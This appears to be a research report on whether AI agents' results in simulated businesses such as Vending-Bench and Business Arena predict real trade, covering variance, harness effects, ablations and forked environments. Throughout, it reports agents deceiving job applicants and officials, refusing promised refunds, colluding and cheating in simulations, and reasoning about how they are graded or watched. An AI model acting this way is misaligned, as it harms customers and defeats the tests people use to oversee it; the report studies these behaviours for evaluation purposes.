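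Andon Market is the most useful of the three, since two of its models had cheated in simulations. No published report describes Luna refusing to pay a refund or lying to a supplier. But Luna, then running on Sonnet 4.6, did not tell some job applicants that it was an AI, which was a small deception of real people for the good of the business. The café's agent, which posed as an employee to officials, was probably running on Gemini, which had behaved well in the simulation. Some dishonesty therefore occurs in real deployments, and the models' records in simulation don't predict very well where it will appear.

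Luna has also had fewer opportunities to cheat. Its customers can look at a candle before they buy it, so they probably ask for fewer refunds than people who get a faulty snack from a machine. It has no rival agents at the same address to form a cartel with. The founders wrote in a blog post quoted by Observer that they monitor every interaction, while most owners would not, and an agent that knows about such monitoring has another reason to behave. Press coverage is also an unreliable source on cheating, because reporters are more likely to notice 1,000 toilet-seat covers for sale than an unpaid refund of $3.50.

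Real customers can also push harder than simulated ones. A simulated customer who never gets a refund cannot turn up at the shop, and a host pointed out on the podcast that the lie had no consequences in the simulation. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, could keep messaging the agent on Slack until it gave in. An agent that tends to take the easiest way out of each conversation would cheat customers who couldn't insist and overpay those who could. It would therefore look ruthless in Vending-Bench and lenient in an office, even if it never considered which one was real.

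The published evidence fits this explanation as well as it fits the other two, but each means something different for an owner. If the agent is only treating the simulation as a game, real customers are safe. If the habit carries over to real markets, all customers are at risk. If the agent responds to pressure, polite customers who ask once are most likely to lose their money, and a trial with persistent testers would not reveal the problem.

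Andon Labs could learn more by counting the refunds Luna promised while it ran on Fable 5 and checking how many it paid, using records the company probably already has. A few cases would not be enough. If Luna had kept all of ten promises, its true rate of broken promises could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because an agent that breaks 26% of its promises has about a 5% chance of keeping ten in a row. If it had kept all of 100 promises, the limit would fall to about 3%. A small gift shop might take years to make 100 such promises, which is one reason Petersson wants to copy real situations into a simulation and repeat them there, provided the agent doesn't notice the copy.

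## Whether the score measures skill at business

Differences between simulated and real markets matter only if a high score reflects business skill inside the simulation. If luck, the software or practice on similar exercises produced the score, the agent has little skill to carry over to a real shop.

### How much luck five runs leave

A model can do well in one simulated run and badly in the next, because its early decisions determine how much stock and money it has later. Backlund and Petersson reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the first Vending-Bench, $2,218 over five runs, but it gained nothing in two of them and ended the worse one with $476.

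Those figures are enough to work out the smallest spread its results could have had. The spread is smallest if the two failed runs ended at $476 and $500 and the other three all ended at about $3,371. The standard deviation s, a common measure of spread, is then about $1,580. A 95% confidence interval, the usual range for a model's true average after n runs, is

average ± t × s ÷ √n

where t is 2.78 for five runs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the interval runs from about $260 to $4,180, and a larger spread would make it wider. The formula works best when most results fall near the average. These runs either worked or collapsed, so the interval is only approximate.

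The same calculation for o3-mini, which came second with $907, gives a range at least as wide as $530 to $1,280. The $1,311 gap between the two averages is too small to rule out luck at the usual 95% standard, even with the smallest possible spreads. An average can also depend on one good run. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, more than its opening $500, although four of its five runs failed within days without making a sale.

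Epoch AI reports that the headline scores in Vending-Bench 2 are also averages of five runs. Newer models collapse less often, so their results probably vary less. In Business Arena, the standard deviation for the five best models was 16% to 35% of their average. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 25% for a vending agent that averages $11,000, and GPT-6 Astra's fee of $810 as the cost per run.

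| Number of runs | 95% interval around the average | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± $3,400 | $4,050 |
| 10 | ± $2,000 | $8,100 |
| 20 | ± $1,300 | $16,200 |
| 50 | ± $780 | $40,500 |

With that much variation, the $245 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 on the leaderboard would not be evidence that either model is better. Even GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 would fall slightly short of the usual standard for ruling out luck.

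Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times in Business Arena and tested how much the ranking depended on luck. They repeatedly split each model's runs into two random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models led both in 98.7% of the splits. They estimated the reliability of a single run at 0.63 and of a ten-run average at 0.94, where 1 means luck had no effect.

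The reliability is so high partly because the models differ so much, with the best averaging nine times as much as the worst. The ten runs don't establish the order of the top three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Their averages have a standard deviation of about $12,900, less than the roughly $16,200 that luck alone would produce among three equally good models. A company could use the arena to identify a leading group, but not to choose among these three.

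All 150 runs also took place in the same simulated world. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test other versions of the market to know whether the ranking holds more widely. A model whose trading style happened to suit this world could win consistently in it but do worse in a different simulated world or a real market. More runs in the same world would not reveal that.

An owner also needs to know how much results vary, because a real shop gets only one run. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost money in one of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 never did, although it averaged 38% less. An owner who could not afford a loss might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5.

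### What the harness adds or takes away

Two results for Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, show that Vending-Bench's simple harness can suit one model better than another, even though the benchmark uses it for every model. The models ran at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks in writing before it acts.

| Model | Final balance at High effort | Final balance at Max effort |
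|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.7 scored higher with more thinking, but Opus 4.8 scored much lower. Andon Labs suspects that the harness's memory limit caused the drop. When the history gets too long, the harness compacts it and loses some details. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max, so the harness compacted its history more than twice as often. A harness with a higher memory limit might have reversed the result.

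Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 notes that Vending-Bench has its own way of managing the model's memory, so the testers did not turn on Claude's feature for editing long histories. A company using Opus 4.8 in a real shop could turn it on. Testing all models with the same software shows how they compare under equal conditions, but companies may want to know how each model performs with the software that suits it best.

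The score also depends on record-keeping. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including one called "biz_state" and another "BUSINESS_STATE". A shopkeeper with records like these would lose money too, so the score reflects a real weakness. But an ordinary stock database would prevent much of the confusion, and a real business would probably have one.

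Results from Anthropic's office shop suggest that such tools can help a lot. The task stayed the same in the second phase, but loss-making weeks became rare after the agent got stricter procedures and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic also introduced newer models in that period, but it credited much of the improvement to the procedures.

If Anthropic is right, scores from a simple harness understate what a model could earn with good software around it. Better software could also change how models rank, because a tool that displays costs most helps models that would otherwise forget to check them. Running Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Vending-Bench with and without the second phase's tools would help separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the newer models.

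### Practice on similar tasks

Opus 4.8's low score surprised Andon Labs. Petersson said the team first suspected a fault in its own benchmark. The team then read in the system card that Anthropic had removed a part of the model's training that was meant to teach business skills, which made the drop less surprising.

According to the card, Opus 4.7's training had included business skills and dealing with adversarial agents, which Anthropic found contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which then behaved better in Vending-Bench but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

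Andon Labs found the same weaknesses. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

The missing training probably explains part of the drop but can't easily explain all of it. Opus 4.8 trailed Opus 4.7 by $7,945 at Max effort and by only $2,184 at High. The training was missing at both settings, so either luck or something else, such as the memory limit, must have widened the gap at Max. To isolate the effect of the training, Anthropic would have to test two versions of Opus 4.8 that differed only in whether they received it.

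Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all tests other than Vending-Bench 2. In one of them, AutomationBench from the software company Zapier, an agent has to complete office tasks in a simulated company, such as updating customer records. Opus 4.8 completed 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 9.9% for Opus 4.7. Yet at Max effort it earned almost three quarters less than Opus 4.7 from the vending machine. Vending-Bench 2 must therefore measure something narrower than general ability, and training can probably improve that narrower skill.

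A score can still reflect business skill if the model has practised, since people also learn to negotiate by practising. Learning to compare quotes and walk away from bad offers would help Opus 4.7 with real wholesalers much more than learning how far a language model playing a supplier will lower its price. Anthropic says its alignment evaluations don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training, but the model could still have learned habits that work only on simulated traders.

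Opus 4.8's weakness in Vending-Bench 2 didn't extend to Business Arena, where suppliers and buyers work differently. In Vending-Bench 2, the older Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, well above Opus 4.8 at either setting. In Business Arena, the two were nearly tied, with Opus 4.8 averaging $93,946 and Opus 4.6 averaging $93,066. This is only a hint about whether the score measures skill at business, because Pan and colleagues did not test Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.6 may not have had the same business training.

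This makes it harder to compare models from different companies. A model trained on simulated trading may score higher than an equally capable model that has never practised it. A better test would be to have Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 run the same real shop and see whether Opus 4.7 still earned more.

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was working on training to improve its models' business skills while keeping them honest. The score had recovered by August. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that month that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance. But Opus 5 may have earned some of that money through the kind of dishonesty Anthropic had tried to remove.

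### Shortcuts and doing nothing

A test can also reward an agent that hasn't done the task. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an airline booking test in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

Doing nothing was also a fairly good strategy in the first Vending-Bench. In the run where Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its business and wrote to the FBI, it never managed to stock the machine, but it still finished with $476, more than the average for four of the nine models. Idleness costs more in Vending-Bench 2, because an idle agent can owe fees for a whole year.

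Business Arena starts each agent with $80,000 and charges it $200 a day for 30 trading days. An agent that never traded would finish with about $74,000, and six of the 15 models averaged less. For those six, the score mainly shows how much they lost by trading. That is useful to an owner, but it doesn't show which of them is closest to running a profitable shop.

Pan and colleagues checked for shortcuts with ablations, which change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed. They wrote trading programs that differed in only one area, such as pricing. One program handled that area in a way the designers considered competent, while others neglected or mishandled it. Most of these comparisons covered several versions of the market, unlike the leaderboard runs. The table gives the average final net worth.

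| Area | Competent policy | Neglect or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing stock | $144,069 using evidence of demand | $80,433 buying only the cheapest goods; $65,816 buying in bulk blindly |
| Pricing | $144,069 covering all costs | $93,806 with a fixed high markup; $35,697 pricing near cost |
| Shipping and tariffs | $99,899 counting them | $70,267 ignoring tariffs |
| Market events | $115,791 checking the evidence | $109,183 acting on every signal; $91,883 ignoring events |
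| Customer service | $90,388 protecting the margin | $57,875 making reckless concessions |
| Unexpected incidents | $106,693 responding to active ones | $103,106 ignoring them; $74,264 chasing false leads |
| Supplier relationships | $104,904 using them carefully | $105,382 ignoring them; $88,462 chasing discounts |

A program can do poorly in this market by pricing too high or too low. The program with the high markup kept a healthy margin but made only 48 sales on average. The one that priced near cost made 573 sales and lost money on them.

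Pan and colleagues conclude that high scores reflect business skill rather than tricks that work only in their simulator. Their results mostly support this, and few other simulations have been checked in such detail. The skills that matter most to the score are choosing stock well and pricing well, each worth $50,000 or more. Handling incidents well instead of ignoring them is worth less than $4,000. Careful use of supplier relationships earned slightly less than ignoring them, so agents in the arena lose money by misusing those relationships but don't gain any by using them well.

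The advertising test suggests that an agent can score higher with the policy the designers consider worse. Small, careful tests added $21.45 of net worth per advertising dollar, compared with $4.94 for spending without checking the results. But the careless program spent almost six times as much, which implies that it added roughly a third more net worth in total. Pan and colleagues judged these programs by return per dollar, whereas the leaderboard ranks agents by final net worth.

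The same people also designed the market and decided what counted as competent, so the ablations show that the arena rewards what its designers intended. A real market might reward something else. The ablations also can't rule out shortcuts the designers didn't think of. For example, a check for ordinary pricing mistakes would probably have missed the sham coffee sales in CoffeeBench.

An agent may also try to work out the simulator's rules instead of studying the market. If it makes money this way, it is using a skill that wouldn't help it run a real shop. Andon Labs found Opus 4.8 considering what punishment the simulation might include for unethical behaviour. Anthropic saw something similar in training, where the model speculated more and more about how its work would be graded, though this did not lead to more unwanted behaviour.

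### The hotel market whose result disappeared

Zhu and Chang (2026) audited their own simulated market in *When Guardrails Look Effective* and found that its main result did not hold up. That result concerned marketplace rules rather than an agent's profit, but the audit shows that an economic simulation can produce a precise but misleading number.

In the researchers' market, one language model sells hotel stays and another buys them. A stay can include extras such as breakfast, a quiet room or late checkout. The researchers wanted to know whether two market rules, which they call guardrails, would help. One stops the seller from learning the buyer's budget, urgency or alternatives. The other lets the seller require only the essential parts of a stay, so the buyer can decline the rest.

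They measured the benefit as welfare, the total gain to buyer and seller:

welfare = value to the buyer − cost to the seller − value of the buyer's best alternative

The price doesn't appear in the welfare calculation because it only divides the gain between the two sides. If a room costs the hotel $120 and is worth $200 to a guest with no other option, the deal creates $80 of welfare whether the guest pays $130 or $190.

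The first experiment used three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 and 30 invented buyers. Welfare rose at every model size when both rules were in force. But the experiment had also changed how the parties made deals. Without the rules, the seller offered one complete package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. With the rules, the seller offered a basic stay with optional extras, and a program picked the best combination for the buyer. The change in format alone could have raised welfare, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the same offer format and choice rule in both conditions.

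| Size of model (parameters) | Original gain in welfare | Gain with the same format and choice rule | 95% interval for the corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to +23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to +56.6 |

The gain nearly vanished for the smallest model and became a loss for the middle one. Only the largest model kept most of its gain, but the interval for the remaining gain includes zero.

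That remaining gain was based on one conversation per buyer in each condition. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers with the largest gains, which averaged +229, and ran three new conversations per buyer with and without the rules. The average gain fell to +37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to +109.3. One buyer's gain became a loss and another's fell to zero. Some decline was likely because the researchers had picked the largest gains, which are usually partly due to luck. About half of the variation in this test came from differences between repeated conversations, even though they had set the model to vary its answers very little.

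They also tested whether the seller pursued profit as instructed. A seller told to follow the rules and cooperate earned 25.8 on average, while one told to look after its own interests earned 57.5. A third, told to press harder for profit, asked about five times as many probing questions as the self-interested seller but earned only 33.8. With only three buyers and two conversations each, these differences could be due to chance. But calling an agent a self-interested seller doesn't show that it behaves like one.

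Zhu and Chang replaced the language model with two fixed programs to test the rules' effects when the seller's behaviour was known. One always made the most profitable offer. It kept all the gains for itself but sold efficient packages, and the rules reduced welfare by 24.5. The other forced buyers to take extras that cost more to provide than they were worth, and the rules raised welfare by 18.7. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so measuring only buyers' gains would have made the rules look equally good.

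From this experience, Zhu and Chang drew up four checks for anyone who wants to draw policy conclusions from a simulated market.

| Check | What the researchers must show | Result for the hotel market |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | agents respond to the goals they have been given | inconclusive |
| Protocol | the conditions differ only in what is being tested | original invalid; corrected version passes |
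| Stability | the effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs | inconclusive |
| Accounting | the report gives completed deals, buyer gains, seller profit and welfare together | passes |

They conclude that the original result is invalid and the corrected one is inconclusive, but stress that this does not mean the rules are ineffective. The results also don't show that more advanced models would fail the same checks, because the tests covered one family of fairly small models and the same model played buyer and seller. The buyers were also artificial, and most had such poor alternatives that they would accept almost any deal.

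The four checks are also useful for simulated shops. Vending-Bench passes the protocol check when it compares models at the same settings, although a shared harness may still suit some models better than others. Comparing the two phases of Anthropic's office shop would fail this check as a test of newer models, because the tools and procedures changed along with the models. For the stability check, five runs are too few to separate closely ranked agents.

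To check incentives, a designer could raise a simulated wholesaler's costs and see whether it asks for higher prices. If it doesn't, bargaining well with it doesn't show that an agent could do the same with a firm that needs to cover its costs.

Vending-Bench 2 scores an agent only on its bank balance, which is a weakness in its accounting. When Opus 4.7 refused to refund customers for faulty goods, its balance was higher by the amount those customers lost.

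## How researchers have tried to test the transfer directly

Ablations and repeated runs can show that a simulated market rewards good decisions, but not whether an agent's results carry over to real markets. Testing that requires comparing the agent's results in simulation with its results in real trade. Several methods do this in part, and they differ a lot in how much they can prove.

### Why calibration does not test the agent

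Calibrating a simulator, which means setting its parameters from real records, provides the weakest evidence of transfer. AutoVend's designers, for example, compared simulated sales with real sales from eight later weeks. But the company that operated the real machines had chosen what to stock, and the AI models ran only simulated machines. The comparison therefore tested the simulated market but not how the agents would perform in a real one.

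The gap G, simulated profit minus real profit, belongs to a particular policy, or way of running the shop. At best, calibration shows that the gap is small for the policy that produced the records:

G(π_operator) ≈ 0

G(π_agent) can still be large if the agent runs the shop differently. For example, AutoVend's check could not validate how its simulated demand responds to price, so the score of an agent that doubles its prices would depend entirely on that unvalidated response.

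Liu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from robotics that involve the agent. One is domain randomization, varying the simulated world at random so that success can't depend on one version of it. For testing, they suggest adding typing errors to messages, making tools time out, and including tools with misleading names or hidden fees. Designers of a simulated shop could also vary price elasticity and the share of late deliveries. If one model beat another in every version, its lead would be more likely to hold in a real market. But designers can vary only what they have thought of. For example, few people designing a vending simulation in 2024 would have included customers who wanted tungsten cubes.

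Liu and colleagues also describe grounding, a method of adjusting simulated outcomes to match real ones with a correction learned from records of real-world actions and what happened after them. For an unusual agent, those records have to come from the agent itself.

### A change of model at the Stockholm café

The café offers a more direct test of the agent, because one model replaced another in the same business. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it first, and GPT-5.5 took over around the beginning of June 2026. Andon Labs tracked the café's cumulative profit before fixed costs. In the chart from Petersson's talk, this profit starts at zero on 19 March, a month before the café opened, drops steeply in mid-April, and reaches almost −$6,000 by early June. It rises modestly under GPT-5.5 but stays below zero.

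According to Andon Labs' announcement, reproduced on a slide, Gemini spent $15,000 with suppliers while the café took in $9,000. The difference accounts for the whole loss, so the chart apparently leaves out the baristas' wages as well as the rent.

Petersson thought that GPT-5.5 seemed to be better at the job, but said the environment was so messy that it was very hard to tell. The chart shows only the total of several changes:

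change in profit = effect of the new model + fading publicity + change of season + stock already bought

GPT-5.5 ran the café without the publicity that probably lifted sales in the spring, which would make it look worse than it was. Leftover stock would make it look better, because Gemini's account includes the purchases made before the opening, and GPT-5.5 may have inherited thousands of napkins and gloves that it didn't have to buy again. The season could have helped or hurt, because more people want to sit outside in June but many Stockholm residents leave the city for the summer. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so it is uncertain whether the change of model itself helped or hurt the café's results.

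*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, compared with an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day in the spring. On many days the model's running fees equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese article, describes an empty food display. Rubel Ali, one of the baristas, said that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because unsold pastries were going to waste. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and groups who came in for lunch left.

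The end of the publicity, the approach of winter and the lack of food could each explain the fall in trade. Only the lack of food was the agent's decision, and the sales figures can't show how much of the fall it caused.

That decision may even have looked good on the chart's measure, because cancelling a pastry order immediately cuts spending with suppliers, and the measure leaves out the wages of baristas with no customers to serve. A café that stayed closed from March to June would have scored zero, almost $6,000 higher than Gemini. A comparison of managers needs a measure that includes wages and rent.

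The comparison could be improved by tossing a coin every few weeks to decide which model runs the café. Over a year, publicity and season would affect both models about equally. This method works well for testing two prices, because a price has little effect after it is changed. But each model would inherit the stock, supplier accounts, staff and promises to customers left by the other, so its results would partly depend on the other's decisions.

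### Forking a real business

An environment fork, Petersson's proposed remedy, deals with a different weakness of live trials, which is that nobody can repeat a real incident.

To make a fork, Andon Labs copies the environment of an agent that has been running a real business at a chosen moment, keeping the agent's accumulated history. The copy then continues in simulation without affecting the real business. Andon Labs can restart the copy from the same moment as often as it likes, with the same model or another one.

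The published example is Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), which introduced four stations, each run by a different model. A listener asked Gemini's station to play "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army that the far right still uses, and the station played it. After listeners objected, it apologised on air on 6 June.

To measure how often agents would do this, Andon Labs forked the station and replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

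The differences between models are too large to put down to luck, but the rates themselves are less certain. If Gemini played the song in 13 of its 25 trials, its true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%. For a model that refused every time, the same calculation as for Luna's refund promises gives the upper limit p at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.11

Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could therefore still agree to about one such request in nine. A station that got one request a day might then play the song three times a month. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row. Running that many trials would be impractical at a real station, but in a fork each extra trial costs little more than the model's fees.

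The replay also counted what the models did. Petersson said that Gemini sometimes noted the song's history in its reasoning, wrote that it had to be very careful, and then played it anyway. Testing only whether the model understood the problem would have missed these cases.

Forks can also be used to test management decisions. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs asked seven models whether to dismiss the San Francisco store employee who had been late for work. In the live store, the staff and incidents were different each time the model changed. Giving every model the same attendance record removes that difference, so it is a fairer way to find out whether slowness to dismiss employees is specific to one model or common among them.

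Petersson also claims that forking dramatically lowers simulation awareness, the agent's suspicion that it is being tested. He said that a model can't possibly tell it is in a simulation during the first few turns, because everything it remembers really happened. On stage he forked the San Francisco store and asked the copy whether it thought it was in a simulation. It replied that it was running a very real store on Union Street. He then told it to delete everything on its computer, and it refused.

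The idea behind the claim is plausible, since an agent whose past is real has no invented past to find flaws in. But one cheerful answer is weak evidence, because an agent with some doubts could have given the same reply. Petersson gave no figures for how far awareness fell or how quickly it returned as the simulated part grew longer.

Once a fork starts running, software simulates the customers, suppliers and staff. The agent's first decision after the fork rests almost entirely on real events, but by the hundredth, most of what it responds to is simulated. A fork is therefore useful for testing whether an agent will grant a 99% discount, but it is a poor way to predict what the café will earn in August. It also can't show whether the customer who got the discount would have come back and paid full price.

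Comparing models in one fork has a further limit, because every model starts from a history that one model created. Opus 4.8 had to answer as the manager of a station Gemini had built up, with an audience Gemini had attracted. The replay shows what Opus would do in that position, but a station Opus had run from the start might have received different requests.

Andon Labs could check how far to trust its forks, because the real store keeps running after each fork is made. It could copy the store every Monday, run each copy 100 times for a simulated week, and compare the results with the store's actual sales that week. If the forks were realistic, actual sales would fall within the middle 90% of simulated results in about 18 weeks out of 20. If sales kept falling outside that range, the comparison would show when the simulated customers stop being useful, perhaps after two days or after ten.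 Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published a comparison like this.

### Live contests between models

Running several models at the same time keeps seasonal changes from distorting the comparison, a problem the café could not avoid. The four radio stations come close to this setup. In late June, Claude's station had about 60% of the listeners. But Gemini's had briefly held almost 70% at the start of the month, so a contest that ended three weeks earlier would have had a different winner. With only one station per model, we can't tell whether a model managed its station better or just had a lucky run of songs.

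Listener numbers also don't measure profit. Claude's station sold an advertising slot for $250, but Petersson's chart of its finances shows that it spent money almost as soon as it came in, some of it on new songs. He saw no sign of long-term investment.

Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, in which models think up their own businesses and compete to earn the most real money, comes closest to a live ranking by profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a contest that began on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required products to reach customers within 24 hours.

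All 15 businesses lost money. According to Andon Labs' page, one that offered funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. Another, called Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. Advertising accounted for $65 of that loss.

This is a better comparison than the café because the models started together with equal money, and each ran several businesses. But the contest lasted only 77 hours, and few new businesses recover their starting costs that quickly, so it mostly rewarded spending little. An agent that spent nothing would have come first. The models also chose what to sell, so the results mix the quality of an idea with the quality of its management. That may be what Andon Labs wants to know about an independent agent, but it is less useful to a shop owner who needs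 a manager.

The contest ran on Pion, which Andon Labs opened to outside operators on 14 September 2026. *Andon Labs lance Pion* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez, describes the platform as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion could eventually supply the live results that researchers lack, but no outside operator appears to have published full accounts yet. Profitable operators will have more reason to publish than the rest, so a fair picture would need results from every business on the platform, including those that closed.

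No published study appears to rank the same models in both a simulated business and live trade, either. GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 in September, and a newer version came first in the live contest, but this is not evidence of transfer. The versions differ, the tasks have little in common, and a random ranking of three models would put the expected winner first a third of the time.

Changes of model at the San Francisco store accidentally created something close to a test. Between March and June, the store switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2, so if simulated rankings carry over, the store should have done worse after the second change. *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes a qualitative improvement at the store and the café as newer models arrived, but that description is too vague to count against the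 simulation. Publicity and season also complicate the store's results, as they do the café's. But Andon Labs recorded the store's daily revenue, sales and model fees, so it could at least publish the comparison.

### Designing the missing study

Vending machines would suit such a study better than cafés because they are cheap, sell similar goods, and can be restocked quickly enough for one person to handle several in a day. The researchers would group sites with similar foot traffic and similar shops nearby, then randomly assign models to the machines within each group. One model could still get a slightly better site by chance, but the researchers couldn't deliberately give the busiest site to a model they favoured.

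Before the machines open, the researchers would run the same models in the simulation and publish their predictions. These should cover each model's profit, its rank and its conduct, such as the share of promised refunds it will pay. Otherwise the researchers could easily look at the real results first and then pick the simulation or measure that happened to match.

Each model would use the same tools and instructions in both settings, and its version would stay fixed for the whole trial. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they like, in principle, the idea of letting each model build the tools that suit it best, but that models are still bad at judging what tools they need and tend to build overcomplicated stock systems.

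The accounts would have to record all the help an agent gets, including every hour people spend restocking, checking and settling complaints. Ideally, the helpers wouldn't know which model they were helping. Customers' opinions can't replace these records. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic ran four parallel versions of a marketplace in which Claude traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. Results differed sharply between versions, but the participants couldn't detect the difference.

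Model fees matter more than the simulations suggest. Petersson's slide of the store's results lists $15,744 in fees by 22 June, against $17,194 in revenue from 512 sales. The fees averaged about $143 a day and came to 92 cents for every dollar of sales. GPT-6 Astra's simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 cost $810, or just over $2 a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a shop with staff gives an agent much more to do than a vending machine. But leaving the fees out of a study could make a model look profitable when its owner was losing money on it.

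Some machines should also go to an experienced human operator and some to a simple restocking program. Without these comparisons, the study could show which agent is best but not whether any agent is worth using.

### How many models and machines it would take

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and n is the number of models, then

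ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. If the simulation carries no information about real profit, every order of the models in the real market is equally likely. Four models have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and one of them matches the simulation. A two-sided test also counts the exactly reversed order, so the p-value, the chance that luck alone gives a result at least as extreme as perfect agreement, is 2 ÷ 24 = 0.083. With four models, even perfect agreement between the two rankings is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

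Five models have 120 possible orders, so identical rankings give a two-sided p of 2 ÷ 120 = 0.017. If two neighbouring models trade places, ρ falls to 0.9 and p rises to 10 ÷ 120 = 0.083. With five models, only identical or exactly reversed rankings are statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

| Number of models | Possible orders | p if the rankings are identical | Lowest correlation with p below 0.05 |
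|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | none |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | none |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | below 0.000001 | 0.65 |

Researchers could reasonably state in advance that they are testing only for agreement, and use a one-sided test. Four models ranked in the same order in both settings would then just pass, with p = 1 ÷ 24 = 0.042. But the result would not be significant if even two models swapped places, which can easily happen by chance when models are closely matched.

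Luck in the real market also lowers the correlation, even when the simulation is perfectly right about which model is better. Roughly, the highest correlation one can expect is

√(reliability of simulated results × reliability of real results)

where reliability is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between models. Business Arena's ten-run averages had a reliability of 0.94. Nobody knows the figure for real vending machines, but suppose that it is 0.3 for one machine, because sites differ so much. With one machine per model, the expected correlation is only about 0.53. With five machines per model, the reliability of the average rises to 0.68 and the expected correlation to 0.80.

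On these assumptions, a test of eight models with five machines each (40 machines) would have roughly a 60% chance of confirming a ranking that really does carry over. Doubling the machines per model, for a total of 80, would raise the chance to a little over three quarters. Adding two models instead would raise it about as much with only 50 machines. Researchers would therefore do better to add models than to add machines per model, as long as the extra models differ in ability.

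Fifty machines are about seven times as many as Andon Labs had in August 2025. Online businesses would be cheaper, and Andon Labs has already run 15 at once with $15,000 of starting capital. It could adapt its contest by giving every model the same list of businesses to run and extending the trial from 77 hours to several months. But copies of the same shop would compete for the same customers, so each would need its own region.

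A study of this size could also test conduct, such as whether a model pays the refunds it promises. If every machine got two justified refund requests a month, a model running five machines would get 120 in a year. If it promised and paid all 120 refunds, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that it breaks at most about 2.5% of such promises, and compare that with its record in the simulation.

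## Commercial tasks in which simulated and real results have been compared

Researchers have compared simulated and real results for several narrower commercial tasks, but not yet for simulated shops. The best comparisons come from online retailers, which tested ordering programs in simulation and then let them buy real stock. These programs are neural networks that make one kind of decision, not language models. JD.com's has fewer than a million parameters.

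### Replaying past demand at Amazon

A large retailer has to decide regularly how many units of each product to order. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, describe a program that learned to do this at Amazon by replaying historical data. The simulator takes what customers wanted in each past week, along with the prices, and works out how much stock the program's orders would have left:

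stock at the end of the week = max(stock at the start + deliveries − demand, 0)

Suppose customers wanted 10, 14 and 6 kettles in three successive weeks. A program that started each week with 12 kettles would have sold 28. One that started each week with 15 would have sold all 30 but held more stock. The same demand figures can be used for both programs because customers don't see a retailer's orders and so wouldn't have reacted to the larger ones.

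Replay therefore needs no model of human behaviour, as long as the orders don't alter demand or prices. Madeka and colleagues argue that orders mostly don't alter prices, because retailers set many prices by matching competitors.

The records don't show how many people wanted a product while it was sold out, so the researchers estimate this from page views. If 5% of the people who view an available kettle buy it, and 100 people view it while it is out of stock, the simulator adds five kettles to demand. A physical shop has no record of people who looked at an empty shelf and left.

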